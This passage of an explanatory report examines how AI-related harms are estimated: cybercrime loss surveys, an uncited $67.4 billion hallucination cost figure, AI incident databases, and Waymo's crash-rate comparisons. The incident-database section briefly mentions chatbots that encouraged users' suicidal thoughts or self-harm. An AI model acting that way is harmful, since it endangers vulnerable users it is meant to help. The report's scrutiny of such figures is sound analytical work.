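$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = $631 billion

The figure of 10 rests on a former FBI official's remark that only 10% to 12% of victims report. Like California's 20%, that is a share of victims, not of money lost. If victims reported 90% of losses, the total would be about $70 billion. The FBI figures also include some money that victims later recover, because they usually report soon after a crime. In certain cases of business email fraud, the FBI freezes or recovers about 70% of the funds.

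Surveys of the public avoid the problem of unreported crime, and the GovAI estimate relies on two of them, one of British businesses and one of American adults. But loss surveys have a weakness that Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research demonstrated in 2011 in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. Most people lose nothing to cybercrime and a few lose a great deal, so one or two answers can supply most of the total. Suppose that one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, and the researchers scale up to 200 million adults:

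$50,000 ÷ 1,000 × 200 million = $10 billion

A survey respondent may have misremembered, exaggerated or typed an extra zero. Such errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Florêncio and Herley noted that in a US government survey of identity theft in 2006, two answers would have added $37 billion to the estimate, more than all the other answers combined.

A larger sample reduces the effect of a single large answer but does not remove it. In a survey of 12,000 American adults, one claim of $50,000 adds about $1.1 billion to the national total, and about $4 billion to a world total scaled up by GDP. Researchers can guard against this by asking for proof of large losses and publishing the total with and without the few largest answers. Surveys of organisations can also count one loss several times. *Advancing Accurate and Objective Cybercrime Metrics* (2020) quotes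 a review that found many surveys had questioned several people from the same organisation, so one virus incident might be counted as many.

Uncertainty about the baseline makes any estimate of what AI adds uncertain too. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, a level of damage at which some AI companies say they would need stronger safeguards. Across their 90% range, the same rise would add between $20 billion and $200 billion. If AI raised losses and clean-up costs but not spending on defence, the central figure would be $80 billion. The GovAI team concludes that the data are too poor to detect such an increase directly, and that AI may help defenders enough to make the net effect positive.

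### The $67.4 billion figure for hallucinations

Many websites repeat the claim that hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model presents as fact, cost businesses worldwide $67.4 billion in 2024. *The Hidden Cost Crisis* (Spivack, May 2025) attributes the figure to "comprehensive studies" but cites only "AllAboutAI, 2025" for it. AllAboutAI is a website that publishes AI statistics and reviews of AI tools.

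Later writers cited one another. The marketing company Four Dots credits AllAboutAI. Parekh, in *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, credits research compiled by Four Dots, and Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* credits "Nova Spivack's research". A reader of all these might think that several teams had reached the same total. Podslice's *AI Hallucinations Cost $67.4 Billion Last Year* even calls the number "Actual documented damage".

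None of the five explains, where it gives the figure, how it was calculated, which companies lost the money or what counted as a loss. No published method is known. AllAboutAI may have had one, but until somebody produces it, the $67.4 billion figure isn't evidence of even the order of magnitude of the losses.

A total such as $67.4 billion could change several times over depending only on which costs it includes. Roaming Pigs reports that knowledge workers spend 4.3 hours a week checking AI output. At $40 an hour for 48 weeks, that is about $8,300 per worker a year. Checking by 8 million workers would therefore account for roughly the whole $67.4 billion, and checking by 50 million would cost more than $400 billion. A total that counted only the damage from undetected errors could be much smaller.

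Checking time is also a gross cost. Parekh reports that employees spent 37% of the time they saved with AI tools correcting and rewriting poor output. If that is right, they kept the other 63%, so the same employees could appear as a loss to their companies in one total and as a gain in another.

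## Checking totals against observed harm

If a large total is right, some of the harm should show up in records that people keep for other reasons, such as death certificates, hospital admissions and insurance claims. An estimator can convert the total into the unit those records use, for the same place and period, and check whether it is compatible with them. This works even if the method behind the total was never published.

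The simple multiplication for ChatGPT Health gave an estimate of 21 million people misdirected in an emergency every day. US emergency departments handle roughly 150 million visits a year, or about 410,000 a day, so the estimate is about 50 times the number of daily visits. If only 1% of the 21 million died, that would be 210,000 deaths a day, more than the roughly 170,000 people who die each day worldwide from all causes.

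A small estimated total can pass this check even if it is wrong. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in both 2022 and 2023, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If chatbots had caused 20,000 of the 2023 deaths, suicides from other causes would have had to fall by about 40% in a year, which is hard to believe. But the national figures can't confirm or refute a claim of 300 deaths, because the total often changes by 1,000 or more from one year to the next.

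Business losses are harder to check. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US securities regulator. When a filing didn't mention the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had lost nothing or had not disclosed a loss. The absence of hallucination losses from company filings is therefore only weak evidence against a figure such as $67.4 billion.

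### Incident databases

Lists of AI incidents miss most harm, though they seem the obvious record to use. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. That average amounts to about 3,900 a year, nearly 11 times the AI Incident Database's 2025 count. The difference comes largely from method, since human editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's software collects news automatically in many languages. Totals for past years also change, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

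Both databases depend on journalists. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says that reporters cover only some incidents and that only some of those reach the database. The press also prefers sudden, dramatic events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report.

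Companies know of many more incidents than the public does. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that put AI agent incidents in the tens of thousands, though most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Laws in the EU and California require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

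A rise in the count doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous, either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that it mixes three quantities, which can be written as:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful incidents per use × share that someone records

Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, incidents per use rose by 55% if use was flat but fell by 22% if use doubled. Mengesha and colleagues suggest concentrating on trends because a constant reporting bias cancels out, but the bias may change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. It suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger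 problem.

Some entries shouldn't be counted at all, and others should be counted only once. Several databases may record the same event, and one product can generate many entries. AI's role is also often unclear. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a list of cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI, had 289 entries by 17 November 2026, but its compilers rated AI involvement as confirmed in only 146. Even confirmed use doesn't show that the attack would have failed without AI. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. He also searched confidential police databases, so he might well have tracked her without the reader.

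Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded harms as a hard lower bound on the true number. Their own example shows why this is risky. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 it found two entries, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it found 12 entries and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

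Only six of those 12 entries describe individuals. Three describe safety tests, which involved no one in distress, and three are composite stories, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The jump from two cases to more than 10,000 therefore seems to reflect what organisations published in 2025 rather than a 5,000-fold rise in harm. This count is not an independent check on OpenAI's estimates, because it is partly based on them.

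### Waymo's crashes per mile

Researchers can measure a much smaller effect if they know the exposure. In March 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or around 46 a year. That is far too few to notice in a country with more than 40,000 road deaths a year. But Waymo publishes how far its cars drive, so others can compare the cars' crash rate per mile with that of human drivers.

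Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

The human crash rate of 3.77 took more work to calculate than Waymo's 0.67. Waymo's researchers started with police-reported crashes and official mileage figures for the counties where the cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road the cars use, leaving out freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes. The resulting human rate is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a company could look much safer or more dangerous just by moving between cities. Waymo research reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific*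 (2026) found that the fatal crash rate on surface streets was 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. Using the national average would overstate the risk in Boston and understate it in Memphis, each by a factor of three.

The comparison also had to use matching units. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the number of crashes per mile is much lower than the number of crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the human rate of *crashes* would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

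Finally, the human rate needed a correction for unreported crashes. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, whereas Waymo has to report every one. Dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 corrects for this difference. Working backwards, the human rate before the correction was about 2.56, which would make Waymo's reduction 74% instead of 82%. The researchers made no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and still found a reduction of 82%.

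### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and anyone can download the data. Even so, a defender of the figures quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded that they would be more credible if they came from someone else.

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published a study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, the reduction was 68%. This reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin,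 where there was little data and Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they counted only 64 for driverless Waymo cars. Chance alone would make the 68% figure uncertain by about eight points either way. The mileage also came from Waymo, so the study isn't fully independent. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026).

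Insurance claims provide another check. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles of driving and found that Waymo's cars had about 90% fewer claims for property damage and injuries, according to NBC Bay Area.

Critics also question whether the cars and the human drivers face the same conditions. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes the engineer Henry Liu, who objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the human rate only partly answers this objection, because the rate still includes other fast roads. The engineer Phil Koopman points out that the cars in California drive about half their miles empty. Some of the reduction may therefore come from having no passengers to injure rather than from better driving. Waymo also updates its software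 often, and a bad update could make the past record a poor guide to future safety.

Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. By January 2026, the cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is one per 64 million miles, compared with a US average of one death per 80 million, but with only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman thinks about 2 billion miles would be enough.

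### Figures that change in repetition

A careful figure can become wrong when someone repeats it without its qualifier. The OECD's incident monitor publishes short summaries marked as AI-generated, with a warning not to report them as the organisation's official views. Two of these summaries, *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* and the entry on Grok, changed figures discussed earlier. The table adds two examples in which people made similar changes.

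| Original | Later version | Lost qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of AI Overviews were wrong in February 2026, and 15% in October 2025, on SimpleQA questions | OECD: incorrect or unsupported "in about 9-15% of search results" | The test used benchmark questions |
| CCDH: about 3 million sexualised images, with no assessment of consent | OECD: "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images" | Nobody had checked consent |
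| OpenAI: "0.05% of messages" contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | A news report: "nearly 400,000" users | The percentage applies to messages |
| Waymo: 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries | Yarin and Anand: "over 90% fewer collisions" | The reduction applies to serious injuries |

The summary of the AI Overviews test also combines two separate results into a range of 9–15%, which isn't the uncertainty in either. That range is too low for a category that includes answers that are wrong "or unsupported". In the February test, 56% of the correct answers lacked full support in their sources, so about 60% of all the answers were either wrong or not fully supported. The summary's total of millions of bad answers a day is also too low, because the New York Times estimate of tens of millions an hour works out at about 1.2 billion a day.

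The news report on ChatGPT mistakenly multiplied 0.05%, a share of messages, by 800 million users to get 400,000. Users sent 18 billion messages each week in mid-2025, so that share equals 9 million messages a week, which could come from many people or few. The report's figure was also only a third of the 1.2 million users implied by OpenAI's own estimate.

Favourable figures change in the same way. Yarin and Anand (2026) write in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that Waymo claims over 90% fewer collisions than humans. Waymo claims a reduction that large for serious-injury crashes and a few narrower categories, but its figure for all injury crashes is 82%.

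### An audit of Waymo's prevented crashes

Waymo also turned its crash rates into a total, announcing in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes this correctly but links to an Electrek article whose web address refers to "841 injuries". The number of injuries prevented is a different quantity, because one crash can injure several people.

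The calculation is:

271.3 million miles × (3.77 − 0.67) per million miles = 841

In the table, "measured" means someone counted the quantity for these cars or these roads, "borrowed" means the value comes from another population, and "assumed" means nobody measured it. The ranges are rough judgements, except the one for Waymo's own crashes, which reflects random variation.

| Factor | Value behind the 841 | Status | 90% range |
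|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | Measured, by Waymo | Negligible error |
| Waymo's injury crashes | 0.67 per million miles, or about 182 | Measured, from reports to the regulator | 160 to 204 |
| Human injury crashes known to police | 2.56 per million miles | Measured by US states, then adjusted by Waymo | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Share of human injury crashes that police never hear about | 32% | Borrowed from a national estimate | 20% to 45% |
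| Share of Waymo's miles that people would otherwise have driven | 100% | Assumed | 50% to 100% |

The last factor is how much human driving Waymo replaces. About half of its miles in California are driven empty between trips. If its passengers would otherwise have driven their own cars, nobody would have driven those empty miles, so only about half of Waymo's miles replace human driving. If they would have taken ordinary taxis, the share would be closer to 100%, because taxis also drive many empty miles.

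Taking the middle of each range (the geometric mean, because the factors multiply), human drivers would have had about 740 injury crashes:

271.3 × 2.56 × 1.51 × 0.71 ≈ 740

Here 1.51 is the correction for unreported crashes and 0.71 is the share of miles. If the errors are independent, together they make the 740 uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Subtracting Waymo's 182 crashes leaves about 560 prevented, with a 90% range of roughly 300 to 960.

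The published 841 is towards the top of that range, mainly because Waymo assumed that people would otherwise have driven all of its miles. Even with every factor at the end of its range least favourable to Waymo, the estimate would be about 150 prevented crashes. However, the share of miles that people would otherwise have driven could be below 50% if many passengers would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. At Waymo's published crash rates, its cars would have added injury crashes overall only if that share were below 18%.
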